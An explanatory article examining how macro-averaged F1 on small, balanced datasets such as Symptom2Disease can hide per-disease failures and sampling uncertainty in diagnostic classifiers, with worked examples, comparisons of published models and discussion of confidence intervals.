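# Does a high macro-averaged F1 on a small, balanced medical dataset overstate how reliable a diagnostic classifier is?

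## How a diagnostic classifier gets a near-perfect score

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that assigns a patient record to one disease from a fixed list. The record can be a set of symptoms, a few sentences of free text, an X-ray or a recording of a cough. Most of these programs are now built with machine learning. A developer collects records that already have a diagnosis, adjusts a model until its answers match those diagnoses, and then tests it on records that weren't used to adjust it. Papers usually summarize the test results as a single score from 0 to 1, which is often above 0.95 on small public datasets. How many diagnoses the program will get right depends on how the score is calculated and where the patients come from, so a score of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean about 95 correct diagnoses in 100, though a reader might reasonably take it that way.

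### From counts to macro F1

The raw material of the score is a confusion matrix, a table of counts with one row for each true disease and one column for each answer the classifier can give. Suppose a classifier knows three diseases, and its test set holds 30 patients, ten with each disease. The counts might come out like this:

| | Answer: dengue | Answer: typhoid | Answer: migraine |
|---|---|---|---|
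| Has dengue | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Has typhoid | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Has migraine | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The 26 correct answers lie on the diagonal, so accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is 26/30, or 0.867. In all four errors, the classifier mistakes one fever for the other.

Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of patients with a disease whom the classifier labels with it. It is calculated along a row. Nine of the ten dengue patients got the right label, so recall for dengue is 0.90. Precision, which medicine calls positive predictive value, is the share of patients given a disease label who have that disease. It is calculated down a column. The classifier answered "dengue" twelve times and was right nine times, so precision for dengue is 0.75. Someone who has dengue should care about recall, while someone who has just received the label "dengue" should care about precision.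 Either one is easy to raise at the expense of the other. For example, a classifier that called every fever dengue would have perfect recall for dengue but poor precision.

F1 puts the two into one figure by taking their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.818 for dengue, 0.778 for typhoid (precision 0.875, recall 0.70), and 1 for migraine. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it stays close to the smaller of precision and recall. With a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

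Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each disease, here (0.818 + 0.778 + 1) / 3 = 0.865. (Some papers average precision and recall first and compute F1 from the two averages, which can give a different figure.) Each disease counts equally in a macro average, however many test cases it has. The usual alternative is a weighted average, in which each disease counts in proportion to its number of test cases.

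The choice between weighted and macro averaging matters much more when some diseases have many more cases than others. Singh (2025), in *Enhancing disease prediction from limited datasets*, classified drug reviews into 140 medical conditions, some with many reviews and some with very few. Singh's best model had a weighted F1 of 0.60 and a macro F1 of 0.41, because it did much worse on conditions with few examples. On a balanced dataset, which has the same number of cases for every disease, the two averages are equal, and macro-averaged recall equals accuracy, as in the table above.

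### Which records the score comes from

A model that had memorised its training records would score perfectly on them, so developers test it on other records. The simplest method is the 80/20 split, in which they shuffle the records, train on 80% and test on the remaining 20%. In a stratified split, each disease makes up the same share of the training records as of the test records.

With a single split, the score depends partly on which records happen to land in the test set. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into k equal parts, trains k separate models, each on all the parts but one, tests each model on the part left out, and averages the k results. With k = 5, each record is used once for testing and four times for training. Developers also use cross-validation within the training data to choose a model's settings, and nested cross-validation combines both uses.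 All these methods depend on there being no leakage, which occurs when information about the test cases gets into the model or into the choices made in building it.

Splitting and cross-validation are both forms of internal validation, because the test records come from the same source as the training records. External validation tests a finished model, unchanged, on patients from another place, time or setting, such as a hospital in another country or the same hospital three years later.

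### Symptom2Disease

Many near-perfect scores for symptom texts come from one dataset, Symptom2Disease, which has been on the data-sharing site Kaggle since 2023. Labbaf Khaniki, Saadati and Manthouri (2025) describe the dataset in *An Advanced NLP Framework for Automated Medical Diagnosis with DeBERTa*. It has 1,200 entries, each with a disease label and a description of symptoms in everyday language. The 24 diseases include acne, the common cold, migraine, diabetes, hypertension, malaria, dengue and typhoid. Each has 50 descriptions, though no clinic would see these diseases in equal numbers. Labbaf Khaniki and colleagues illustrate their model with a similar text, which the model classifies as chickenpox. The writer reports a high fever, red spots and rashes over the whole body, tiredness and loss of appetite.

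In *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, Ahmed (2026) found that the descriptions are short, ranging from 12 to 55 words and averaging about 31. Ahmed points out that hospital notes are much messier, with shorthand, laboratory results, medication histories and patients with several illnesses at once.

Nobody seems to know exactly where the texts came from. Ahmed found no detailed documentation of their origin and declined to assume that real patients wrote them. Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2025) are less careful in *CLIN-LLM*. They call the entries "clinical cases" and "patient records" and say each includes structured vital signs, though the file that Labbaf Khaniki and colleagues describe has only the label and the text. A "typhoid" label may therefore be based on a patient's examination and blood test, or on someone's idea of what a typhoid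 patient would write.

An 80/20 split of this dataset gives 960 training texts and 240 test texts, or 40 and 10 per disease.

### One test set, several models

Ahmed's October 2026 study tested whether a large language model is worth its cost on this task. It used Clef-Flash, a model from the internet company Cloudflare with about 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Clef-Flash takes in the patient's text together with the 24 possible answers and gives each answer a probability in a single pass, whereas a chatbot writes its answer piece by piece. Clef-Flash therefore cannot reply with a disease that is not on the list.

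Ahmed fine-tuned the model, or continued its training, on the 960 labelled texts. To fit the training onto one graphics card, Ahmed left the main body of the network unchanged and trained only some small added components and the part that scores the answers. Training took 35 minutes and raised accuracy on the test texts from 65.00% to 82.08% after one pass through the training texts, 88.33% after two, 94.17% after three and 95.42% after four, where it stayed. Ahmed had no separate set of records for deciding when to stop, and kept the version with the highest accuracy on the test texts.

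For comparison, Ahmed trained much simpler models on the same 960 texts. These use TF-IDF, an old method that turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word or pair of neighbouring words. A number is high if its word or pair appears often in that text and in few others. A linear model then gives every word a weight for every disease, adds up the weights and picks the disease with the highest total. It uses no other information about language or medicine. If "silvery" occurs mostly in psoriasis texts, the word will count heavily towards psoriasis.

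Ahmed tried two linear models, a support vector machine and a logistic regression, which differ in how they find the weights. A third model, a random forest, takes a vote among 500 decision trees. Ahmed chose the models' settings by five-fold cross-validation within the training texts, then evaluated each final model once on the test texts.

| Model in Ahmed's study | Correct of 240 | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
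|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, support vector machine | 237 | 98.75% | 0.9876 |
| Word counts, logistic regression | 237 | 98.75% | 0.9876 |
| Word counts, random forest | 232 | 96.67% | 0.9665 |
| Clef-Flash, fine-tuned | 229 | 95.42% | 0.9551 |
| Clef-Flash, not fine-tuned, run locally | 156 | 65.00% | not reported |
| Clef-Flash, not fine-tuned, run on Cloudflare's servers | 151 | 62.92% | 0.5985 |

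The word-counting linear models made 3 errors and the fine-tuned model made 11. Ahmed did not keep the large model's answers for each case, so a paired test of the difference was not possible. Still, there is no sign that the large model's 9 billion parameters improved accuracy, and the linear models need less than a thousandth of a second per text on a laptop. Ahmed explains that the texts are short and have distinctive vocabulary, so a dataset like this one cannot show what a large model might add on longer and more varied clinical writing. That seems right. If adding up word weights classifies 237 of 240 cases correctly, the task requires little beyond recognising which words go with which label.

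The bottom rows show Clef-Flash without fine-tuning, which has the same network and general knowledge as the fine-tuned version but missed more than a third of the cases. On Cloudflare's servers, it got none of the ten bronchial asthma texts right before fine-tuning and all ten after. When Ahmed instead added short summaries of each disease, based on the US government's MedlinePlus reference, accuracy on the servers fell from 62.92% to 61.67%. The same summaries raised a related 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy slightly, from 66.25% to 67.92%. By comparison, fine-tuning on labelled examples from the dataset itself added 30 points.

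Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, found a similar result with a different model and technique, using a 22-disease version of the dataset and 212 test cases. DeepSeek-V3.1, a general-purpose language model, scored 63.7% with no examples. It scored 84.4% when the prompt contained as many training examples as would fit, and 89.2% when it had guidance that another program had written from the training examples. In both studies, a capable general model starts in the low-to-middle 60s and improves once it has the dataset's own examples. Neither experiment can show how much of the improvement comes from learning medicine and how much comes from learning how these particular texts describe each disease.

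Other teams report similarly high scores. Hasan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model trained on biomedical papers and report 98% for both accuracy and F1, also with ten test cases per disease. Their per-disease table implies five errors in 240 cases. Labbaf Khaniki and colleagues enlarged the dataset with paraphrases, made by machine-translating the texts into German and back, and report 99.78% accuracy and an F1 of 99.75%. They list earlier results between 97.08% and 99.58%.

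Each team made its own test split, so Ahmed does not treat the published scores as directly comparable with the new ones. The 99.78% score cannot come from a single run on 240 test texts, where one error gives 99.58% and no errors give 100%. It must come from a test set of another size or from some kind of averaging, and it does not show that its model is better than Ahmed's linear models, which scored 98.75%.

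### What "reliable" could mean

A doctor who asks whether a classifier is reliable could have any of four things in mind:

- It is right on new cases from the same source as its training data.
- It is right for each disease on its list, including the one this patient has.
- It is right in another clinic, where patients differ and describe themselves differently.
- It is honest about its own uncertainty, in the sense that answers given with 90% probability turn out correct about 90% of the time. Statisticians call this calibration.

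A classifier can have some of these properties without the others. It may be excellent on average but poor at diagnosing dengue, or well calibrated in the hospital that supplied its training data but badly overconfident elsewhere.

A macro F1 on held-out records estimates how well the model would classify new cases from the same source, provided that the test texts were new to it and nobody used them to make choices during development. It offers only indirect evidence about individual diseases because it averages their scores. Readers need the full table to see the score for each disease.

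A held-out macro F1 gives no evidence of how a classifier would perform at other clinics, because every test record came from the same place as the training records. Ahmed therefore lists validation at several institutions, with different patients and local disease rates, among the steps still needed before anyone uses such a model at patient intake.

F1 also ignores calibration, because it depends only on which disease the model ranks first. A correct answer counts the same at 51% confidence as at 99.99%, and so does a wrong one. One of Ahmed's side experiments shows why the difference could matter to a doctor. Ahmed wrote a short description of psoriasis, with an itchy red rash, cracked and bleeding skin and silvery scales, and the fine-tuned model gave psoriasis a probability above 99.99%. Ahmed then deleted the clause about the scales. The remaining description was fairly unspecific,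 and Ahmed notes that a clinician would probably still consider several diagnoses. The model switched to impetigo, a bacterial skin infection, at 99.59%. This was a single invented patient, and Ahmed did not measure calibration on the test set.

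## What averaging over diseases hides

A macro F1 of 0.955 over 24 diseases could mean that a classifier does about equally well on all of them, or that it is perfect on most and poor on one or two. Readers can't tell which from the average alone. Two different formulas are also called macro F1, and it is often unclear which one a paper used.

### Two formulas with one name

For K diseases, with a precision P and a recall R for each, the two formulas are:

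Average of F1 scores = (1/K) × sum of 2PR / (P + R)

F1 of averages = 2 × mean P × mean R / (mean P + mean R)

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the F1 of averages is always at least as high as the average of F1 scores, and that the two are equal only when precision equals recall for every disease. The average of F1 scores combines each disease's precision with its own recall, so a disease with a precision of 1 and a recall near 0 gets an F1 near 0. In the F1 of averages, another disease's high recall can make up for the low one.

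The gap between the average of F1 scores and the F1 of averages can approach 0.5. One of Opitz and Burst's examples has two classes and 10,200 cases. The classifier finds all 100 cases of the first class, but it also gives that label to 10,000 of the 10,100 cases of the second, so it labels only about 2% of all cases correctly. The average of its F1 scores is 0.02, and the F1 of averages is 0.505.

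Gaps like that occur only when a classifier's errors are very lopsided. When Opitz and Burst simulated classifiers on balanced data, the two formulas differed by at most 0.8 percentage points with four classes and 1.7 points with 13. The fine-tuned model in Ahmed's study has mean precision of 0.9605 and mean recall of 0.9542, so its F1 of averages is 2 × 0.9605 × 0.9542 / (0.9605 + 0.9542) = 0.957, compared with the average of F1 scores that Ahmed reports, 0.9551.

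A difference of 0.002 is too small to change whether anyone trusts a model, but it could change the order of a ranking in which papers compete over tenths of a point. Readers often can't check which averaging method was used. Ahmed lists the method behind Hasan and colleagues' F1 of 0.98 as not stated. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (Opitz, 2024) reports that only 23.8% of 42 overview papers from a series of language-processing competitions gave a formula for the metric. One competing team trained its model without knowing that the organisers would score it by the F1 of averages.

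### Why balanced data gains little from a macro average

Researchers adopted macro averages for data in which some classes are much larger than others. Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients have a cold and 50 have pneumonia. A program that always answers "cold" has an accuracy of 0.95. Its recall is 1 for colds and 0 for pneumonia, so its macro recall is 0.50, and its macro F1 is 0.49. The biomedical guide *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a milder example with 100 cases in three classes. The classifier gets 80 right, but its recall in one of the smaller classes is only 50%, which lowers macro recall to 74.4%. Opitz collected typical reasons papers give for choosing a macro score, and most of them concern unequal class sizes.

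In a balanced test set, macro recall equals accuracy. If each of K diseases has n test cases and the classifier gets c of them right, recall for that disease is c/n. The average of these recalls is the total number of correct answers divided by K × n, which is the accuracy. Opitz shows more generally that macro recall is the accuracy a classifier would have if every class were the same size. Ahmed's fine-tuned model has a macro recall of 0.9542 and an accuracy of 95.42%, both of which are 229/240. Reporting both figures for a balanced test set therefore adds no information.

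Macro F1 can differ from accuracy because it also depends on precision, but the difference is tiny when both scores are near 1, about 0.0001 for Ahmed's linear models. The gap is larger when a model fails on particular diseases. Before fine-tuning, Clef-Flash had an F1 of zero for three diseases on Cloudflare's servers, and its macro F1 was 0.03 below its accuracy. On a balanced test set, a near-perfect macro F1 is therefore only slightly better evidence than a near-perfect accuracy that the model isn't failing on one disease.

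### A disease the classifier never finds

A classifier tested on 24 diseases with ten cases each could label every dengue case as typhoid and make no other mistake. Its F1 for dengue would be 0. It would find all ten typhoid cases, but ten of its 20 typhoid labels would be wrong, so typhoid would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The other 22 diseases would each have an F1 of 1.

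Macro F1 = (22 × 1 + 0.667 + 0) / 24 = 0.944

Accuracy is 230/240, or 0.958. Either number would look respectable in an abstract, yet this classifier has never recognised a dengue patient.

A second classifier could also make ten errors but spread them over ten diseases, by mislabeling one case of each disease as the other in five pairs. Each of those ten diseases would have an F1 of 0.9, and macro F1 would be 0.958. The two classifiers' macro F1 scores differ by 0.014, although the first is useless for one disease and the second is slightly imperfect for ten.

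The more diseases a classifier covers, the less its macro F1 drops when it misses every case of one of them. With ten diseases, the same complete miss leaves a macro F1 of 0.867, which readers might question. With 100 diseases, it leaves 0.987.

On a balanced test set with 24 diseases, 0.944 is the highest macro F1 that a classifier can reach while missing one disease entirely, so Ahmed's 0.9551 rules out a complete miss on those 240 texts. But a classifier that recognised only two of the ten dengue cases, called the other eight typhoid and made no other errors would score higher, at 0.960. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), an overview of such scores, states that a high macro F1 indicates good performance on all the classes, but with 24 diseases this holds only when the score is very close to 1.

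### Dengue in Ahmed's results

Ahmed published precision, recall and F1 for every disease, so it is possible to look behind the 0.9551. Eleven of the 24 diseases have perfect scores. These five have the lowest F1:

| Disease | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue | 0.667 | 0.80 | 0.727 |
| Hypertension | 1.000 | 0.80 | 0.889 |
| Typhoid | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| Chickenpox | 0.833 | 1.00 | 0.909 |
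| Diabetes | 0.833 | 1.00 | 0.909 |
| Average of all 24 | 0.9605 | 0.9542 | 0.9551 |

Four of the model's 12 dengue diagnoses were wrong. The correct labels were typhoid, allergy, fungal infection and cervical spondylosis, a neck disorder. The model also missed two of the ten dengue cases, labeling one chickenpox and the other typhoid. Dengue is therefore involved in six of the model's 11 errors, but its low F1 reduces the average by only 0.011.

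Ten cases are too few to measure performance on dengue well, and the precision of 0.667 applies only where all 24 diseases are equally common. Still, anyone thinking of using the model should want more data on dengue in particular, and a reader who saw only the overall score of 0.955 would have no reason to ask about it.

### What F1 leaves out

A full list of F1 scores would still be missing things that a doctor needs. The formula given by scikit-learn's *f1_score*, a function in a widely used software library, makes this easy to see. For one disease, it is:

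F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

F1 counts misses and false alarms only as a combined total. In Ahmed's results, hypertension and diabetes have almost the same F1, but the model missed two of the ten hypertension cases and raised no false alarms, whereas it found every diabetes case and raised two false alarms. False alarms would usually be preferable to misses in screening, where a second test follows, but one might prefer misses before a risky treatment.

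The formula also ignores where a missed case went. Ahmed's model labelled one peptic ulcer text as reflux disease, and doctors often treat both with drugs that reduce stomach acid. It labelled one dengue text as chickenpox, a mistake that could leave nobody watching for the bleeding that makes dengue dangerous. Each counts as one error. (F1 can be too harsh as well. In nine of the 11 errors, the right disease was among the model's top three, which would help a doctor who reads a short list.)

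Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that a missed disease and a false alarm almost never do equal harm. Their example is a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. Surgeons who use the usual cut-off, a 10% probability of cancer, accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour they treat properly.

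F1 can favour the wrong test when the harms are this unequal. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, compared four hypothetical tests for a cancer that 20% of patients have and that becomes incurable if doctors miss it. They assumed that the most biopsies doctors would accept to find one cancer was somewhere between ten and 20. Per 10,000 patients, their sensitivities and specificities work out as follows:

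| Test | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Unnecessary biopsies | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 1,200 | 800 | 800 | 0.60 |
| Sensitive | 1,800 | 200 | 3,200 | 0.51 |
| Highly sensitive | 1,900 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.48 |
| Extremely sensitive | 1,980 | 20 | 4,240 | 0.48 |

Switching from the specific test to the extremely sensitive one means 4,220 more biopsies and 780 more cancers found, or between five and six biopsies for each extra cancer. By the doctors' own standard, the switch is worthwhile. Yet the specific test has the higher F1, even though it misses 800 cancers.

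Both papers are about yes-or-no questions, and not all of their criticism applies to a classifier that chooses among 24 diseases. For example, Van Calster and colleagues object that F1 ignores patients whom a model correctly clears of the disease. That matters less in a macro average, because a patient without dengue has another disease on the list and counts toward the F1 for that disease. The point about unequal harm still applies, but it is more complicated because the harm depends on both the true disease and the one the model predicts.

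For such cases, *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a set of recommendations from a large group of image-analysis experts, generally advises using expected cost. The developer assigns a penalty to each kind of confusion, and the expected cost is the total penalty divided by the number of cases. Suppose a missed dengue case has a penalty of 20 and any other error has a penalty of 1. The classifier that calls every dengue case typhoid then has an expected cost of 200/240, or 0.83. The classifier with ten scattered errors, one of them a missed dengue case, has an expected cost of 29/240, or 0.12. The first classifier's expected cost is about seven times the second's, although they have the same accuracy and almost the same macro F1.

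The factor of 20 is invented, and doctors might never agree on a real one. Leaving out such weights doesn't avoid the problem, because accuracy counts every error equally, and macro F1 comes close to doing so on balanced data. Hardly anyone would defend treating errors on acne and pneumonia as equally serious.

F1 also leaves out the probability a model assigns to its answer. Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 performance measures on two criteria. The first was whether a measure rewards correct probabilities. The second was whether it either measures statistical performance alone or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both criteria.

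### The case for a single number

Reporting macro F1 is defensible when someone has to rank 20 models, because it reduces each model's 24 pairs of precision and recall to one score. It also gives rare diseases the same weight as common ones.

Metrics do need an order of priority. *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers* directs reviewers to look for one primary metric with a rationale, and ideally a set of metrics as well. The reporting guideline *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* requires researchers to justify their metrics by the clinical implications of different errors. Custom doesn't meet that requirement, but in Opitz's sample of competition papers, 73.8% either gave no argument for their metric or used a phrase such as "As is standard".

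Ranking by an average can also favour a model that does poorly on one class. Opitz re-examined a 2017 competition in which 37 systems sorted tweets into three classes by sentiment. Two systems tied for first place with a macro recall of 68.1%, the measure the organisers used for ranking. One of them had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% for the three classes. The fifth-placed system had recalls of 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, which gave it a lower macro recall of 66.9%, but its accuracy was higher than either winner's. Which is better depends on the use, but if the classes were three diseases, a clinic that couldn't accept a low recall on any of them would probably choose the fifth-placed system.

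The argument about rare diseases holds for unbalanced data but doesn't apply to Symptom2Disease, where no disease is rare. Opitz shows that even on unbalanced data, macro F1 doesn't treat classes strictly equally, because the precision for one class depends on how common the other classes are. Macro recall doesn't have this problem.

The geometric mean of the recalls, which Opitz suggests for tasks where every class matters, could serve as a single score that is sensitive to poor recall on one disease. For 24 diseases, it is the 24th root of the product of their recalls. A single recall of zero makes the result zero, so the classifier that never finds dengue drops from 0.958 to 0. For Ahmed's model, however, the geometric mean is 0.952, close to the ordinary mean of 0.954. It would catch a complete failure but would not have revealed the problem with dengue, where the model's main weakness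 is precision. It seems better to rank models by whichever average suits the purpose and also report the results for each disease, for anyone who has to rely on one of the models.

### What to print beside the average

The details take almost no extra work to provide, since every macro F1 is calculated from a confusion matrix. With 24 diseases the matrix has 576 cells, which is a lot for a printed page, but most of them are empty when the classifier is good. Ahmed also lists the errors in a table of 11 rows, each with the true disease and the model's answer. Because every disease has ten test cases, a reader can use those 11 rows to work out the precision, recall and F1 for each disease, and can weight some errors more heavily than others.

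Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each class, since a single score for all classes can hide poor performance on one of them. In scikit-learn's `f1_score`, `average="macro"` returns the average of the F1 scores for all diseases, and `average=None` returns the score for each disease.

The lowest per-disease F1 should appear next to the average, including in the abstract, along with its counts and the formula used for the average. One sentence is enough for Ahmed's model: "Macro F1 was 0.955 (the average of 24 F1 scores, with ten test cases per disease), and the lowest F1 was 0.727, for dengue, where the model found 8 of 10 cases and 4 of its 12 dengue diagnoses were wrong."

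## How little a few test cases per disease can show

Ahmed's recall of 0.80 for dengue comes from ten texts. On ten other dengue texts, the same model might have recognised all ten, or only six. Any test set is a small sample of the cases a classifier could meet, so its score differs by luck from the score on all of them. Statisticians call this difference sampling error, and it can go either way. A small test set makes a score uncertain but doesn't by itself make it too high. If many developers each tested the model on ten fresh dengue texts, their results would average out to the true recall. (Picking the best of many uncertain scores does push the reported figure up, but then the fault lies in the picking.)

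Most of those developers could still get a figure that is too high. If the true recall is 0.954, the model's average over all diseases, a test on ten cases gives a perfect 1.0 about 62% of the time and 0.9 or less the rest of the time. The overestimates are more common but smaller than the underestimates, so over many tests the results average out to the true recall.

### What a perfect score rules out

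A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with a result. For a perfect score, the exact method, also known as Clopper–Pearson, needs only one line of arithmetic. If the true recall is R and the cases are independent, the chance of getting n out of n right is R multiplied by itself n times. The lower end of the interval is the R at which this chance is 2.5%, half of the 5% that a 95% interval allows for error:

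Lowest compatible recall = 0.025^(1/n)

| Test cases, all correct | Lowest compatible recall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

A model that gets ten out of ten could therefore find every patient with the disease or miss three in ten. Symptom2Disease has only 50 texts per disease, so even a model that classified all of them correctly could have a recall of 0.93. To rule out a recall below 0.95, a developer would need to test the model on at least 72 cases of the disease and have it miss none.

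If a test has one case for each of 24 diseases, recall for each disease can only be 0 or 1. A classifier that got all 24 cases right would have a macro F1 of 1. Those results suggest an overall accuracy of at least 0.86, but they show almost nothing about how reliably the classifier recognizes any particular disease.

The exact method also works for imperfect scores, though the arithmetic requires a computer. Finding eight of ten dengue cases gives an interval for recall of 0.44 to 0.97. Getting eight of 12 dengue diagnoses right gives an interval for precision of 0.35 to 0.90.

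Ten cases can still show a very large difference. Before fine-tuning, the model running on Cloudflare's servers recognised none of the ten bronchial asthma texts, which is compatible with a recall of at most 0.31. Afterwards it recognised all ten, which is compatible with a recall of at least 0.69. Fine-tuning clearly improved its recognition of asthma texts like these, but ten cases are too few to tell whether its recall is now 0.75 or 0.99.

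### Perfect diseases by chance

Ahmed lists 15 diseases for which the fine-tuned model found all ten cases, among them malaria, migraine and pneumonia. A model that was equally good at all 24 diseases would probably have produced a similar list, so the list is weak evidence that the model is better at these 15 than at the other nine.

If every disease had a true recall of 0.954, the chance of ten out of ten would be 0.954 to the tenth power, or about 0.62, for each of them. Over 24 diseases, that makes 15 perfect scores. The rest of the results fit almost as well:

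| Correct out of ten | Diseases in Ahmed's test | Expected if every recall is 0.954 | Expected if half are 0.99 and half 0.918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| 9 | 7 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 7 or fewer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Ten cases per disease are too few to show whether the model is equally good at every disease. The last column describes a model that misses about eight times as many patients with some diseases as with others, and it fits the results nearly as well as a model that is equally good at all of them.

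If the model's true recall were the same for every disease, a second test with ten new texts per disease would produce a different list of diseases with perfect recall. The list would include only about nine of the original 15, plus five or six of the other nine. A paper may fairly report that its model made no errors on 15 diseases in this test, but it shouldn't present them as the diseases the model can diagnose reliably.

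Claims about many diseases at once need even more caution. A 95% interval misses the true value up to 5% of the time, so one or so of 24 intervals could easily be wrong. Yuan and Jiang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining*, give formulas for joint intervals for accuracy, F1 and other measures of yes-or-no classifiers. Joint intervals are wide enough that they all contain their true values at once 95% of the time. A cruder approach is to divide the 5% risk equally among the 24 diseases. Getting all ten test cases of a disease right is then compatible with a recall as low as 0.50.

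Chance also affects the lowest recalls. If every disease had a true recall of 0.954, there would be an 84% chance that the classifier missed at least two of the ten cases for at least one disease. The two missed cases each for dengue and hypertension are therefore weak evidence of a problem with either disease.

The false alarms are better evidence. Four of the model's 11 wrong answers were "dengue". If each wrong answer were equally likely to be any of the other diseases, the chance that any disease would get four or more would be only about 2%. Ahmed suggests that the model predicts dengue too readily when a text mentions general fever, rash or aches. The model probably does have some such weakness, but ten cases per disease are too few to show how large it is.

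### Intervals for accuracy

The textbook interval for a proportion, the Wald interval, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the measured score and n is the number of test cases. For 229 correct answers out of 240, the interval runs from 0.928 to 0.981. The formula works badly when p is close to 1, and when p is exactly 1, the part after the ± sign becomes zero.

Ahmed uses the Wilson interval instead, which runs from 0.920 to 0.974. It contains every possible true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score. (The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error.) The Wilson method calculates each standard error from the possible true accuracy, not from the measured score, so the interval doesn't shrink to a point when the score is perfect. The interval extends further below 0.954 than above it, as it should for a score this close to 1.

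In a Symptom2Disease test of 240 texts, each text is worth 0.42 percentage points of accuracy. The Wilson interval for Ahmed's linear models, which got 237 right, runs from 96.39% to 99.57%. That covers almost the whole range of earlier results that Labbaf Khaniki and colleagues list, from 97.08% to 99.58%. The teams also used different test sets, so their ranking is very weak evidence about which model is best.

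The comparison between the linear models' three errors and the fine-tuned model's 11 is stronger, because all the models were tested on the same texts. Ahmed lacked the records for a paired test, but the error counts confine its result to a narrow range. If the fine-tuned model also got wrong all three texts that a linear model did, two equally good models would differ by this much or more only 0.8% of the time. If the two models had no errors in common, the figure would be 5.7%. The linear model's lead is therefore unlikely to be luck, though with no shared errors it would just miss the usual 5% threshold.

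### Intervals for macro F1

Macro F1 isn't a proportion, so the Wilson and exact methods don't apply to it directly. On a balanced test set, macro F1 is usually close enough to accuracy for the Wilson interval to serve as a rough guide. There are also two ways to calculate an interval for macro F1 itself.

The bootstrap is the more flexible method. A computer draws 240 cases at random from the 240 test cases, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. It calculates macro F1 on the cases drawn, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The range of the remaining results is the percentile bootstrap interval. The procedure needs only the true disease and the model's answer for each case, so the model doesn't have to be retrained.

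Alternatively, the confidence interval can be calculated with a formula from *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021), which derives one for each of the two definitions of macro F1. Each formula uses the confusion matrix to estimate how much the score would change if each count were slightly different, then combines these effects into a standard error. Ahmed's published list of errors is enough to apply the formula. For the macro F1 of 0.9551, it gives a standard error of 0.0126 and an interval from 0.930 to 0.980.

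Takahashi and colleagues checked their intervals on simulated data with three classes. The share of intervals that contain the true value, known as coverage, should be 95%. With equally common classes, coverage was 90% for 25 test cases and 94% for 100. When one class made up 80% of the cases, coverage was 79% for 25 test cases and 91% for 100. Coverage was close to 95% from 500 cases upwards. They did not test anything like 24 diseases with ten cases each, so the interval of 0.930 to 0.980 may be somewhat too narrow.

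### When every test case is right

If a classifier gets every test case right, the bootstrap resamples only correct answers. Every resampled test set then has a macro F1 of 1, and the interval runs from 1 to 1. Takahashi and colleagues' formula gives the same interval, because its estimated standard error is zero when the confusion matrix has no errors. Neither method can account for errors that are absent from the test data, so this interval doesn't prove that the model is perfect.

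Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, measured how often confidence intervals for recall contain the true value. With a true recall of 0.95 and ten relevant cases, the percentile bootstrap interval contained it only 38% of the time, and the Wald interval 40%. This is mainly because a classifier with a recall of 0.95 finds all ten cases about 60% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to a single point at 1.

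Anglin's remedy is to add invented cases before drawing the artificial test sets. For recall, these are one correct answer and one error, so ten out of ten becomes 11 out of 12. Some of the artificial test sets then contain the invented error, occasionally several times, and the interval has a width again. As the real test set grows, the two invented cases matter less and less. For ten out of ten, the methods compare as follows:

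| Method | 95% interval for recall after 10 out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Wald | 1 to 1 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 1 to 1 |
| Bootstrap with two invented cases | 0.75 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.72 to 1 |
| Exact | 0.69 to 1 |

For the F1 of a yes-or-no classifier, Anglin adds one invented case to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix (correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct rejections). In simulations where 10% of the cases were positive, the resulting confidence intervals contained the true F1 about 95% of the time under nearly all conditions. With 30 to 100 cases in total, intervals from the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 90%.

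The method doesn't carry over directly to 24 diseases. With one invented case in each of the 576 cells, the invented cases would outnumber the 240 real ones and lower the accuracy of Ahmed's model to 0.31. Someone could add fewer cases or fractions of a case, but Anglin didn't test this. For a perfect macro F1 on a balanced test set, the exact interval for accuracy seems the best substitute. When all 240 cases are classified correctly, the lower end of that interval is 0.985.

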